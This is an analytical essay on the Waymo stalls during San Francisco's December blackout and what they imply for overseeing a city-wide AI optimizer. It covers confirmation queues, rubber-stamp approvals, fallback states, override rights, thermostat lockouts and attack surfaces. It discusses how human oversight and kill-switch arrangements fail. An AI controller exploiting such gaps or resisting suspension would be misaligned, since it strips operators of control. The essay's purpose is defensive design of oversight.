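On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark along major roads, and police directed traffic by hand. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

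Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also send remote staff a request to confirm its choice, a precaution the company introduced early in its deployment. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

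The city's transport agency described the effects to the state regulator in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. In one conflict, firefighters got the call to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m. and arrived at 2:20, but had to spend time moving a Waymo car that was blocking traffic so that more crews could get in.

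At 5:14 p.m. a dispatcher sent an ambulance to an address near Natoma and 7th streets, and a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's emergency-responder hotline at 5:28, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.

At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent driverless-car companies a message to avoid the area. The first crew arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocking the whole of Grant Avenue held up another crew. A dispatcher who called the hotline was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the first message.

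Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One person spent 53 minutes on the line, a third of the total. Dispatchers spent most of their time on these calls waiting, on a day when their office received about 40% more emergency calls than usual. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. There had been a warning six months earlier, when five hotline calls on one June afternoon brought no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

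Waymo reports that it suspended service at 5:55 p.m., but complaints peaked between 6 and 8. Suspending service stops new trips but doesn't remove cars already on the streets. The company told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

### Stops, cars and blame

Waymo disclosed that its cars had 1,593 "stoppage events", in each of which a car stalled for more than two minutes. After a public hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported this as a number of cars, writing that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled. That cannot be right, because only 829 were in the area. The stops average nearly two per car, but some cars may have stopped several times and others not at all. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages from the same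 hearing.

In 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. The other 4% is about 64 stops, which fits SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals. The 96% figure doesn't measure how long the stops lasted, so a car that blocked a lane for 50 minutes and then drove away would count as resolved, just like one that waited three minutes.

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, recorded 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted multiple calls about the same incident once and left out complaints that gave no location. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one driverless car, and reports of a fifth mentioned emergency services. In seven, a Waymo car had blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes.

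Even if each of the 42 incidents covered several stops, residents and city staff reported only a small share of the 1,593 stops. Most stops may have been brief and bothered nobody, or people stuck in a citywide traffic jam may have had more pressing concerns than reporting one stationary car. Both explanations fit the totals, and telling which is closer to the truth would require knowing the length and location of each stop.

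SFMTA's records exist to support emergency work, not to evaluate driverless cars, and the agency acknowledges that the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Fire calls rose by 58%, for instance, largely because a power cut traps people in lifts and sets off building alarms. Staff had little time to write down what they saw, so the agency considers its count of blocked public transport far too low.

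The comparison with the previous Saturday therefore shows that trouble with driverless cars rose sharply during the blackout. Measuring how much worse the cars made the evening would also require data on how often human drivers blocked the same streets. The individual cases are stronger evidence, because the city knows which vehicle stopped the ambulance and for how long.

### How a support desk falls behind

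Waymo hasn't disclosed how many remote staff it had for each car, so this example uses invented numbers to show how quickly a modest overload can become unmanageable. Suppose 40 people answer requests and each request takes three minutes. Each person can handle 20 requests an hour, so together they can handle 800. On an ordinary evening, they receive 400 an hour and half the staff are idle, which a manager might reasonably consider a generous margin.

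A blackout then raises the number of requests to 1,200 an hour. The desk can answer only 800 an hour, so after two hours 800 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a request now will wait an hour for an answer. Nobody on the desk has slowed down or made a mistake. If requests then drop back to 400 an hour, delays will continue for another two hours while the desk clears the backlog.

Smith, a law scholar who specializes in automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that managing the queue of requests poorly can make delays even longer than the staff shortage alone would. Images from the blackout showed Waymo cars blocking one another. If staff answer the car at the back first, it still cannot move and will have to ask again.

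If a quarter of the answers are wasted like this, the desk settles only 600 requests an hour. After two hours, 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one takes two hours to settle, twice as long as it would without the waste. Smith suggests that untangling such a jam may require treating the cars as parts of one system and moving particular cars first.

Smith wrote before Waymo had explained the failure, and speculated about several possible causes. One was an overloaded queue. Another was that the blackout had cut the wireless connection between the cars and the staff. A third was that the staff could reach the cars, but the cars' software rejected every action the staff recommended. Waymo's account supports the first explanation, but does not rule out the others in particular cases.

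Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. According to Wang, product director Chinmay Jain told the hearing that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars that meet dark signals don't need to contact remote staff. In the invented example, if 800 of the 1,200 hourly requests concerned dark signals, this would leave 400, the number on an ordinary evening. Answering all 1,200 would take 60 staff, 40 of whom would be needed only in a blackout.

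Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. If 5% of the requests are urgent, that is 60 an hour, which three of the 40 staff could handle without a long queue if the requests came in evenly. But somebody has to recognize which requests are urgent. A stationary car may not detect that the vehicle behind it is an ambulance, while the dispatcher who knows this is on hold.

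These changes should help in another blackout like December's. They are less reassuring about an emergency that raises questions Waymo has not anticipated, such as an earthquake that blocks roads and cuts off mobile phones. Sending a message to the whole fleet also creates a new risk, because every car relies on the same message. If it wrongly reported an outage, many cars could skip a check they needed.

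### Human oversight at the worst hour

Human oversight can fail when many decisions need approval at once. This matters for a joint optimizer because people who worry about one often want a human to approve its difficult decisions. Waymo's confirmation checks were a form of human oversight, and the company reports that they had worked in smaller outages, but they failed in San Francisco when one event led many cars to request confirmation at once. The arrangement Sharma and Pursiainen call a human "in the loop" would have the same weakness if the optimizer requested approval whenever it was uncertain, since a blackout would make it uncertain about nearly everything.

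If staff must approve each of the system's actions separately, the number needed is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the minutes each one takes, divided by 60. A city should calculate this for its worst plausible evening. If the signals, bus depots and delivery vans together sent 3,600 requests an hour, each taking three minutes, the city would need 180 trained people on duty. On an ordinary evening it might need 20. A city is unlikely to pay the other 160 to be on standby, so this form of oversight would probably fail in a disaster.

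Overloaded staff can also keep up by giving each request less thought. If the 40 staff in the earlier example spent two minutes on each request instead of three, they would clear 1,200 an hour and the queue would stop growing. The city's records would show that a human had approved every action on time. But staff may need the third minute to notice that an action is dangerous, and a log of approvals would not show that they had skipped it. To detect this, an auditor would need to compare how long staff took, and how often they refused, on busy and quiet evenings.

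A joint optimizer's requests are also harder to answer separately than a taxi fleet's. If two staff members each approved a different depot's request to charge buses, they could overload a feeder that had room for only one request, just as two separate controllers can. Staff would need to see one another's pending decisions, and someone would need to judge those decisions together.

During an emergency, people would usually do better to decide on rules than on individual actions. One authorized person could instruct every vehicle in the blackout area to treat dark signals as four-way stops, or forbid bus charging on a damaged feeder until 9 p.m. Either decision could replace hundreds of requests. But a mistake would spread just as widely, so the person should have more than three minutes to decide, and a second person should check the decision.

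The staff's workload matters less if a machine can wait safely for an answer. Smith says that if a car pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than its makers assign it. A car that pulls over can wait an hour without doing much harm. For the equipment a joint optimizer controls, the equivalent of pulling over is a tested fallback state, which the next section covers.

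### The dispute over stoppage data

Driverless taxis in California need permission from both the Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether the vehicles may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. In November 2024, CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* required companies to report more, including more detail about stoppages. The state therefore receives information that could settle much of the argument about the December blackout.

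San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, cannot see how long Waymo's cars were stopped or how close they were to fire stations, hospitals and public transport lines, because Waymo has claimed confidentiality. The agency argues that stops on public roads are a matter of public safety and that it needs the data to plan for emergencies. For example, if it knew that several cars had stalled between a Waymo depot and a fire station, the city could practise for that.

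According to SFCTA, Waymo also declined at the March hearing to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had per vehicle, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. An outsider would need these figures to repeat the support-desk calculation with real numbers.

Waymo told the CPUC that experts would have to review the stops by hand to evaluate them. The mistaken "1500 robotaxis" figure shows that totals alone can mislead. A list of the stops with times and places would have prevented that mistake, so Waymo's point supports releasing the details more than withholding them. SFMTA proposes that city staff and the company review the data together.

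Reviewing the data jointly would help the city, but no one else could check the result. The CPUC could go further by adapting the approach it proposed for a similar dispute, in which Tesla argued that a description of where and when its cars can operate contains trade secrets. As proposed in September 2026, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) would require companies to publish a map, road types, hours, weather conditions and speeds, but not the technical information behind them. The public still could not learn where the cars get stuck. Applying the same approach to stoppages would make the time, place and length of each one public while keeping the software's internal records private.

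The proposal is part of R.25-08-013, the rulemaking in which San Francisco filed its figures. It began in August 2025. The city had asked the CPUC to give disaster planning early priority. It wanted companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies, test the plans in joint exercises and revise them as the fleets grew. It also wanted the CPUC to reject confidentiality claims about stoppages as soon as possible, because ride-hailing companies had been litigating similar claims for more than a decade.

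The commissioner in charge set out the issues in April 2026, according to CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), which concerns a separate complaint about children riding alone. The September proposal covered airports, suspended permits, exemptions, operating areas and vehicles without steering wheels, but not stoppage data or disaster planning. It left only the question of whether children may travel alone for later in the rulemaking's first track, so the city's requests will have to wait for a later track, if the CPUC takes them up at all.

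The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 5–0 in early December to allow more robotaxi services at airports. Hale (2026) reports in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* that the commissioners dropped the CPUC's own approval step, though each airport still has to agree. The September text would have kept CPUC staff approval for driverless services, so the final rules differ from it on at least that point. It also left the rulemaking open, which lets the city continue to press its case.

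Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, reported in August that Waymo could expand in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas and enter Sacramento and San Diego. San Francisco had told the CPUC that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. If so, the state gave up some leverage by approving the expansion before settling the rules on emergency planning.

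Other parts of the state government have moved faster. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), a new law, SB 1246, allows local fines of up to $10,000 when driverless cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028. The ambulance's 40-minute delay suggests an obstruction long enough to qualify. The car on Grant Avenue might not have qualified, because the city's timed record of the call for its removal covers only ten minutes. Cities have another reason to want the data, because the fines depend on how long a car was in the way.

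*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. Ride-hail drivers and local officials want the state to go further and have called on the California Public Utilities Commission to hand regulation to local leaders, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Local control would put decisions closer to the people who answer emergency calls, but a company operating across the Bay Area could then face different rules in every city on a single trip.

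### Wuhan and Daejeon

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the taxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. A permit suspension followed. As in San Francisco, cars in different places, with different passengers, stopped on the same day.

A failed server, a faulty software update and a lost connection would all look the same to someone stuck behind one of the cars, but they have different remedies. A second server would help if the first failed, and introducing updates to a few cars at a time would help with faulty ones. Cars that lose their connection need to be able to reach the side of the road without help. If an investigation found only a "system failure", a city would not know which of these remedies to demand from its own supplier.

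On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. The fire directly damaged only 96 of the 647 systems that officials shut down. The rest stopped because they depended on the same site, which could no longer provide the conditions the servers needed. The affected services, which included postal services and digital identity cards, had little in common except their location.

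The fire also destroyed G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' files, which held about 858 terabytes and had no backup elsewhere. Keeping a second copy in the same building would not have helped much. Suppose each of two copies has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other. The chance of losing both is then 1 in 10,000. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that destroys the building raises it to about 11 in 10,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the fire, so a third copy in the same building would barely reduce it.

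### How much these cases reveal about a city-wide optimizer

A driverless taxi fleet resembles an AI system that runs a city's traffic, energy and logistics. Its software moves heavy vehicles through public streets, one company can change how all of them behave, and the same staff help all of them when they get stuck. But the fleet provides only one service, and its operator can take the vehicles off the streets when something goes wrong, whereas a city can't withdraw its traffic signals or power cables.

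The Daejeon data centre is a closer match in the range of services it supported. But those services did not share an objective function, and no software there harmed one service to benefit another. Their failure shows the danger of putting many services in one place. A city could reduce that danger by running the optimizer at two distant sites, but this would not protect it from a bad weight or a faulty update, because both sites would run the same software.

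A joint optimizer could combine the fleet's control over physical equipment with the data centre's range of services. Whether its failure would stop the city depends on what each service can do alone. If every traffic signal keeps a local timing plan, losing the optimizer might only slow traffic for an evening. Wrong commands would be more dangerous than none, because the local equipment would continue to carry them out.

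The San Francisco outage also supports the case for connecting services. The cars detected dark signals one at a time and sent a separate query about each, although the utility could have known roughly which streets had lost power. A system that linked the grid to the traffic signals could have alerted every vehicle at once, and perhaps kept the taxis away from the burning substation. Waymo's new outage message does part of this. A city could get much of the benefit by sharing outage data, without giving one system control over both services.

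Using several suppliers would reduce some of the risk. San Francisco expects more driverless-car companies, and a faulty update from one would leave the others' cars running. But a blackout would turn off the traffic signals for all of them, and if they use the same mobile phone network, losing it could cut them all off from their support desks. A city would have to check what its suppliers share before relying on having several of them as protection.

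Dependence on one platform also makes it harder to punish the operator. California could bar Waymo from freeways because passengers had other ways to travel and its cars could still use ordinary streets. If one system ran the traffic signals, chargers and ambulance routing, an official who found it dangerous might hesitate to suspend it, because the suspension could disrupt all of these services at once. The operator would know this, and could resist demands for changes or data with less fear of losing its permission to operate.

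## How failures are contained and who can stop the system

An official can safely suspend a joint optimizer only if the equipment it controls can keep working without it. Some of that equipment already has its own protection against faulty controllers, broken lines and failed sensors, which engineers developed long before anyone proposed running a city from one system. Each layer of protection stops only some failures, and a person has to intervene when one gets past them all. That person needs the authority to act and a fallback state for each service, which is a simpler mode that staff have tested in advance.

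### In the signal cabinet

The lowest layer of protection is the conflict monitor, a device in the roadside cabinet that stops a faulty controller from showing green to streams of traffic whose paths cross. MARC (2023), the regional council for Kansas City, describes it as separate hardware that overrides the controller and sets every light at the junction flashing. The combinations of lights that may be green together are wired into a circuit board rather than set in software, so a bad command from an optimizer cannot change them.

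*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) explains that the monitor also catches yellow and red lights that are too short, but not harmful timings that involve no conflict, such as red in every direction. An optimizer could therefore give a side road four seconds of green every three minutes without setting off the monitor, so a separate limit has to prevent that. *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, a US template for cities buying signals that adapt to traffic, includes a minimum and maximum length for each green phase, which the city sets and the software must stay within.

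Flashing signals keep a junction safe but slow traffic down. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red on every approach after a malfunction, which makes every driver stop. The monitor prevents collisions at one junction, but it does not stop a city from losing many junctions at once. Someone must also reset each monitor by hand. If 200 junctions tripped on the same evening and each took half an hour to reach and reset, ten crews would need ten hours.

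The monitor can fail too, so Washington State's transport department, WSDOT (2024), tests each one with simulated conflicting signals and voltage failures. During the test, a technician replaces the card that lists the permitted signal combinations with a laboratory card. The test therefore doesn't check the original card, and a separate inspection would have to catch any wrong combination it permits.

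### On the grid

When generation falls short of demand, the frequency of the whole grid drops. Relays at substations measure the frequency locally and disconnect blocks of customers as it falls past preset levels. This automatic under-frequency load shedding needs no instruction from a control room or an optimizer, and it can stop a sudden shortage from becoming a total collapse. It cannot protect a single overheated cable, because the grid's frequency may be normal at the time. In Spain, load shedding made the voltage problem worse.

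A joint optimizer could weaken this protection without changing the relays. Suppose the first block of feeders the relays disconnect usually carries 50 MW, including 20 MW of bus charging. If the optimizer has moved that charging to feeders outside the block, the relays will remove only 30 MW, and the frequency may keep falling until they disconnect the next block. The optimizer therefore needs a constraint that keeps enough load on the feeders the relays will disconnect.

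Grid operators also try to keep the system able to survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator, a rule called N-1. Suppose two transformers that can each carry 10 MW together supply 12 MW. If one fails, the other has to carry all 12 MW, which is more than it can handle, so N-1 limits the load to 10 MW. An optimizer without this rule would count another 8 MW as spare and might fill it with vehicle chargers.

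N-1 does not cover two losses at once, such as a fire that destroys two transformers. It also requires operators to restore the margin after each loss, which FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio could not do because they did not know a line had failed. A city should add failure of the optimizer to the list of single losses. The optimizer's plan would then have to leave every feeder within its limit even if the optimizer stopped at the worst moment.

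### Zones, speed limits and local control

Dividing the city into zones stops a faulty sensor in one district from retiming signals across town. The US template for adaptive signals includes groups of signals that operate independently, with boundaries the city defines. It also has an option to let the software redraw the groups as traffic changes. That may improve traffic flow, but a boundary the optimizer can move will not reliably contain its mistakes. Zones also don't protect against a bad weight or update that the operator installs in all of them.

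A city has to decide whether its power and traffic zones should match. If they match, staff can easily see which district has a problem, but its residents may lose power and traffic signals at the same time. If they don't, one broken feeder can disturb signals in several traffic zones. As long as clinics and similar sites have another source of power, matching zones are probably better because staff can understand and test them.

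A cap on how much the optimizer may change in each cycle limits the damage from brief errors. Suppose a faulty meter would cause it to cut 4 MW of charging. With a cap of 0.5 MW every five minutes, ten minutes of false readings would cut only 1 MW. But if nobody noticed the error, the full 4 MW would be cut after 40 minutes. The cap would also delay the right response to a real overload, so it should apply to the optimizer, not to the local relays that protect cables.

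The slower pace matters because people may otherwise learn of a problem too late. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) urges caution with AI that directly controls equipment, since trouble can escalate before operators notice it. Operational technology is the hardware and software that run physical equipment, such as signals and substations. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with eight other security and law-enforcement agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries.

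CISA advises operators to decide in advance when equipment should return to control without AI. In the template's examples, traffic signals go back to a timetable or run independently when software, communications or too many detectors fail. Staff can also order this for one group of signals or for all of them. This protection works well when the central system stops communicating, but it is weaker when a detector keeps sending wrong readings that look plausible, because the software doesn't count that detector as failed. A timetable written for an ordinary evening may also work badly in a heat wave, and signals can't follow any timetable without electricity.

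A staged roll-out catches some problems before they reach everyone. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, moving to realistic equipment that is not in service, and then testing on the live system. A city could then switch to the new version one zone at a time. But if a fault appears once in 200 days on average, a 20-day trial has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Other faults appear only at full scale. Pausing 500 chargers of 7 kW each removes 3.5 MW of load, which might have little effect in one zone, but doing so in ten zones at once removes 35 MW. The operator should keep the previous version ready to restore, even after the last zone has switched.

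### The right to override

Most of these layers respond to physical danger or broken equipment. They would not react to a controller that stayed within every limit while repeatedly cutting power to the same people. Mushkani's "Right-to-Override" proposal covers that case as well as emergencies, and sets out who may intervene, on what evidence and for how long.

| Override | Who may order it | When | Time limit |
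|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Duty engineers | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated municipal controller | Equity, accessibility or service quality passes an adopted limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board with community representatives | Material, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Engineers may order a stop before they have full evidence if immediate harm is plausible, but they must log the stop and submit it for review. A board hold requires a public notice and a plan to reduce the harm. Any resident may request an override, though only the municipal controller or the board can grant longer ones. Each override produces a public report and a log that other software can read.

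Mushkani suggests four kinds of trigger and expects each city to choose its own figures. The illustrative limits are a disparity ratio of 1.2, 30 minutes of lost accessibility for a group in 24 hours, a predicted hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, and a minimum service quality that varies by service. The effect of the hazard limit depends on what it covers. It would allow about one hazard every 14 months if it applied to the city as a whole, but about one every ten hours if it applied separately to each of 1,000 signals.

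An override switches the service to a fallback state:

- **Power:** cuts rotate among customers, with a cap on the gap between groups and exemptions for clinics and lifts. Generation and power flows follow N-1.
- **Buildings:** temperature and ventilation stay within recognized standards while people who need protection are present.
- **Traffic:** signals follow fixed timings with a walk signal in every cycle, and buses get priority on chosen routes.

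Staff may use only fallbacks that the city has tested in simulations and drills. Before launch, the city would also walk through scenarios with past data, run the controller in shadow mode and rehearse decisions with community organisations. Municipal staff and groups representing older people, disabled people and tenants helped Mushkani define the fallbacks, but they did not endorse the numerical limits.

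The proposal is inconsistent about what happens when a measurement passes its limit. In the published algorithm, the software applies the fallback immediately, while the draft policy requires the municipal controller or the board to decide on longer overrides. Automatic action is faster than waiting for a person, but it lets one bad reading interrupt a service. A city could combine the two by having the software start a short fallback that ends unless a person extends it.

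Mushkani also offers a proof that if the fallback keeps the disparity ratio at or below 1.2 at every moment, the ratio for the whole period will stay within that limit too. This fails when the groups use power at different times. Suppose protected customers need 9 megawatt-hours in the first hour and 1 in the second, while everyone else needs 1 and then 9. Both groups lose half their supply in the first hour and a tenth in the second, so the ratio is 1 in each hour. Over the two hours, protected customers lose 4.6 of their 10 megawatt-hours and everyone else loses 1.4 of 10, a ratio of about 3.3. The guarantee holds if the two groups' demand rises and falls together. Otherwise, the fallback also has to limit the ratio of their cumulative losses.

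### What the simulations support

Mushkani tested the override in three simulations, one for each kind of service. In the simulated day of load shedding, the override lowered the disparity ratio for customers with medical or accessibility needs from 5.61 to 0.69. The simulation fixed the total power cut, so the result cannot show whether protecting some customers would force a real grid to cut more power overall.

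A ratio of 0.69 also means that the other customers now face larger cuts relative to their demand. Their ratio is 1.45, which would trigger an override if they were the designated group, since the limit is 1.2. Equal proportional cuts would have taken about 19 megawatt-hours from the protected customers, but the fallback took 14.2. There is a good case for taking less than an equal share from them, since a power cut can be far more dangerous to someone who relies on medical equipment. But a city that wants this should state how much extra protection it intends, because a one-sided limit allows any amount.

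In the second simulation, older people stay at a community centre until 10 p.m., but the software turns the heating down at 8. When staff told the system that people were still there, this eliminated two hours of discomfort and the building used 77 kilowatt-hours more, about 1.1% of its total. That is a small increase, but the original problem was a wrong schedule, which an accurate booking calendar might have fixed without any override.

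The traffic fallback added 6.0 seconds to the average vehicle's delay but cut the average pedestrian's wait by 48.2 seconds, so total waiting time fell as long as there were fewer than about eight vehicles for every pedestrian. The median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 seconds to 55.9. Buses also kept closer to their intended spacing, with the average deviation falling from 1.59 minutes to 0.87.

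A median pedestrian wait of more than 60 seconds triggered the pause in that simulation. If the old controller returned unchanged when the pause expired, waits would rise to about 90 seconds and trigger another pause. A 72-hour pause therefore helps only if someone uses the time to change the settings.

Because all the data are synthetic, the results show only that a fallback can correct a badly chosen objective with modest drawbacks under favourable conditions. The three services also had separate simulations, so the results cannot show how one service's override would affect another. If 100 community centres each kept their heating on as in the simulation, they would add nearly 4 MW of demand to the grid for two hours, possibly on a cold evening when the power fallback was already rationing supply.

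### A joint fallback plan

Two fallbacks can each pass their own test and still fail when used together. For example, a depot might have 40 bus chargers of 100 kW each on a feeder with 2 MW to spare. The optimizer normally brings the buses back in two groups of 20, and the chargers' fallback is to charge each bus on arrival. This fallback passes when tested alone because the first group finishes charging before the second arrives. But if staff stop the whole optimizer, the traffic signals also return to fixed timings, which may delay the first group until the second catches up. All 40 buses then plug in together and draw 4 MW, twice what the feeder can spare.

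The city could avoid this by setting the chargers' fallback to half power, which limits all 40 buses to a combined 2 MW. Charging would take twice as long, so some late buses might not leave on time. The transport department would need to know that in advance. A joint plan has to cover such effects for every service. The table gives examples for the imagined city.

| Service | Possible fallback | What it needs | What it could disrupt |
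|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Fixed timings with a walk signal in every cycle | Mains power or charged batteries | Bus arrivals and van queues |
| Bus chargers | Half power for every bus | Chargers that keep this setting without the network | Late departures |
| Home cooling | Residents regain control in stages | Timers in the thermostats | Load on the feeder |
| Delivery vans | Drivers follow a saved route | A copy of the route on the phone or on paper | Traffic on the main road |

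Returning to automatic control can be as risky as leaving it. Home cooling, for example, needs to be restored in stages because demand can be unusually high after a pause. Suppose 2,000 air conditioners draw 3 kW each while running. On a normal evening, half are running at any moment and use 3 MW in total. After a long pause, every home is warm, so all 2,000 may start together and use 6 MW.

The plan should name the person who can stop each service, the person who can stop all of them, and a deputy for both. It should also prevent contradictory orders. In the US Federal Highway Administration's template, *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems*, only one user at a time can control the settings database for an intersection, and an administrator can remove a user with fewer rights. A joint optimizer needs a similar rule across departments, or the utility could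 restart chargers that the transport department has just stopped.

FHWA's template lets an operator's override end by hand or when a timer expires. A timer guards against forgetting, as when an analyst at the regional coordinator MISO left a monitoring program's automatic schedule switched off before the 2003 blackout. But a timer could restore a dangerous controller while engineers are still looking for the fault. Mushkani doesn't specify what happens if four hours pass and the danger remains. It would probably be safest if the timer alerted a second person and the service stayed in its fallback state until that person decided.

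Staff need a way to communicate without public telecommunications, which failed in parts of Spain and Portugal. The plan also needs a current list of people who use medical equipment at home, and a way to reach them. This is often missing even for ordinary power cuts. In a report by Denver7 (2026), a Colorado television station, an advocate for advance shutoff notices said that roughly 35 of the state's 52 energy providers had no way to send them to customers.

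A tabletop exercise can reveal that two departments each expect the other to make the decision, but the city has to disconnect the optimizer from real equipment to discover that the chargers ignore the command to run at half power. These live drills should start with one zone at a quiet time and later include busier hours. The night shift should take part, along with the specialists who wrote the plan. Organizers should add a false sensor reading and a failed phone line, and time how long each service takes to reach its fallback state. Each drill should end only after staff have returned everything to automatic control.

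### When residents cannot override

On 30 August 2022, the energy company Xcel locked about 22,000 customers in Colorado out of their thermostats for several hours. An unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with temperatures above 90°F (32°C) and heavy use of air conditioning. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, one thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and some customers reported on social media that indoor temperatures had reached up to 88°F (31°C), though these reports don't show how common such temperatures were.

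The customers had joined a voluntary program that paid them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. They could normally reverse Xcel's adjustments, but not during an "energy emergency" (Washington Examiner, *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'*, 2022). An Xcel vice president told Denver7 that this was the first time in the program's six years that customers had been locked out of their thermostats. Tony Talarico, whose partner's thermostat was locked, had no idea it could happen.

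Xcel had some warning that its communication was poor. In April 2022, after an evaluation of the program, its utility Public Service Company of Colorado promised in its *Summary of 60-Day Notice* to communicate better about enrolment and events. Later descriptions were still unclear. Google, which makes one of the thermostats, told customers that they could stop participating at any time by changing the temperature. On the same page, it warned of "critical" events without specifying whether customers could opt out of those the same way.

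A reasonable argument for the lock is that one household's override can harm another. If each thermostat saved 1 kW, 22,000 of them would save 22 MW. If 40% of customers opted out, the saving would fall to 13.2 MW, and the company might have to find the other 8.8 MW by cutting some homes off completely. But the company cannot tell from a thermostat reading whether the person at home is merely uncomfortable or seriously ill.

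A city could keep most of the saving from locking thermostats if it released the lock automatically when a home gets dangerously warm and exempted people with medical needs in advance. Anyone else could opt out but would lose that year's payment. These rules have to be programmed into the thermostat before the emergency begins. Under Mushkani's proposal, a resident could file a request, but the lock might end before the municipal controller answered. The duty engineer could act immediately but might work for the company that ordered the lock.

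During hot weather in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) also publicly asked customers to use less electricity between 3 and 10 p.m., for example by setting thermostats to 78°F or higher. Customers kept control of their thermostats, but grid operators cannot rely on a voluntary request as much as on locking thermostats. A city that relies on residents to use less electricity when asked has to plan for some of them refusing.

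### Keeping operators able to take over

Stopping the system is of little use if staff no longer know how to run the service without it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety problems that the AI has missed. These skills can disappear gradually as people leave. If 15% of operators leave each year, fewer than half of those who ran the service by hand will still be there after five years. Their replacements may have managed the signals manually only in training.

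Operators can keep their skills by regularly running one zone themselves. Traffic there may flow slightly worse during these shifts, but the city can also test its fallback plan. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. In Ohio, FirstEnergy's operators had similar evidence in reports from neighbouring utilities but trusted their screens instead.

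Frequent false alarms make good judgement harder. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but goes off in 1% of checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, it detects 99 faults and raises 999 false alarms. Operators who learn that about ten out of eleven alarms are false may reasonably start to ignore them. CISA therefore wants operators to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real ones, because an accuracy figure like 99% can hide this problem.

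CISA also wants AI to have only limited control of equipment without a human in the loop. Requiring the operator to approve every action could overload staff, as Waymo's confirmation requests did. The guidance allows a more practical arrangement, in which the system refers a decision to a human only when a safety threshold, a separate sensor or a change of operating state requires it. The optimizer could then shift small amounts of charging by itself but would need permission to cut power to homes.

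CISA is stricter about language models, advising that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology because they can produce plausible but false information. Models have improved greatly since that guidance came out in December 2025. Even a more reliable model would need independent protection, though, because a rare mistake could affect every service it controls.

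### The controller as a target

An attacker who took over a joint optimizer could affect several services through one system. The services' data would also be collected in one place, and CISA warns that attackers can use centralized operational data to plan more targeted damage. The public bodies responsible may be poorly prepared. California State University, San Bernardino (CSUSB) notes that agencies managing traffic signals are often small, short of money and unable to compete for cybersecurity experts.

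CISA's preferred design sends data out of the equipment's network without giving the AI permanent access back in. This works for a dashboard or software that only advises people. A joint optimizer must also send commands to signals and chargers, so it cannot follow that design completely. The city could limit the return path to a short list of commands. For example, a bus charger might accept a power level between zero and its safe maximum but reject any attempt to change the maximum. Such a check would limit an attacker and a faulty optimizer equally.

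Attackers could still do harm with individually permitted commands, for instance by switching thousands of chargers on and off together. Limits on the rate of change help, provided the optimizer cannot alter them. FHWA's template restricts each user's rights by area, time of day and ownership of the equipment, so one stolen password does not necessarily give access to the whole network. CISA adds that logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from people and other machines. Investigators could then tell whether the optimizer or an operator had sent a command.

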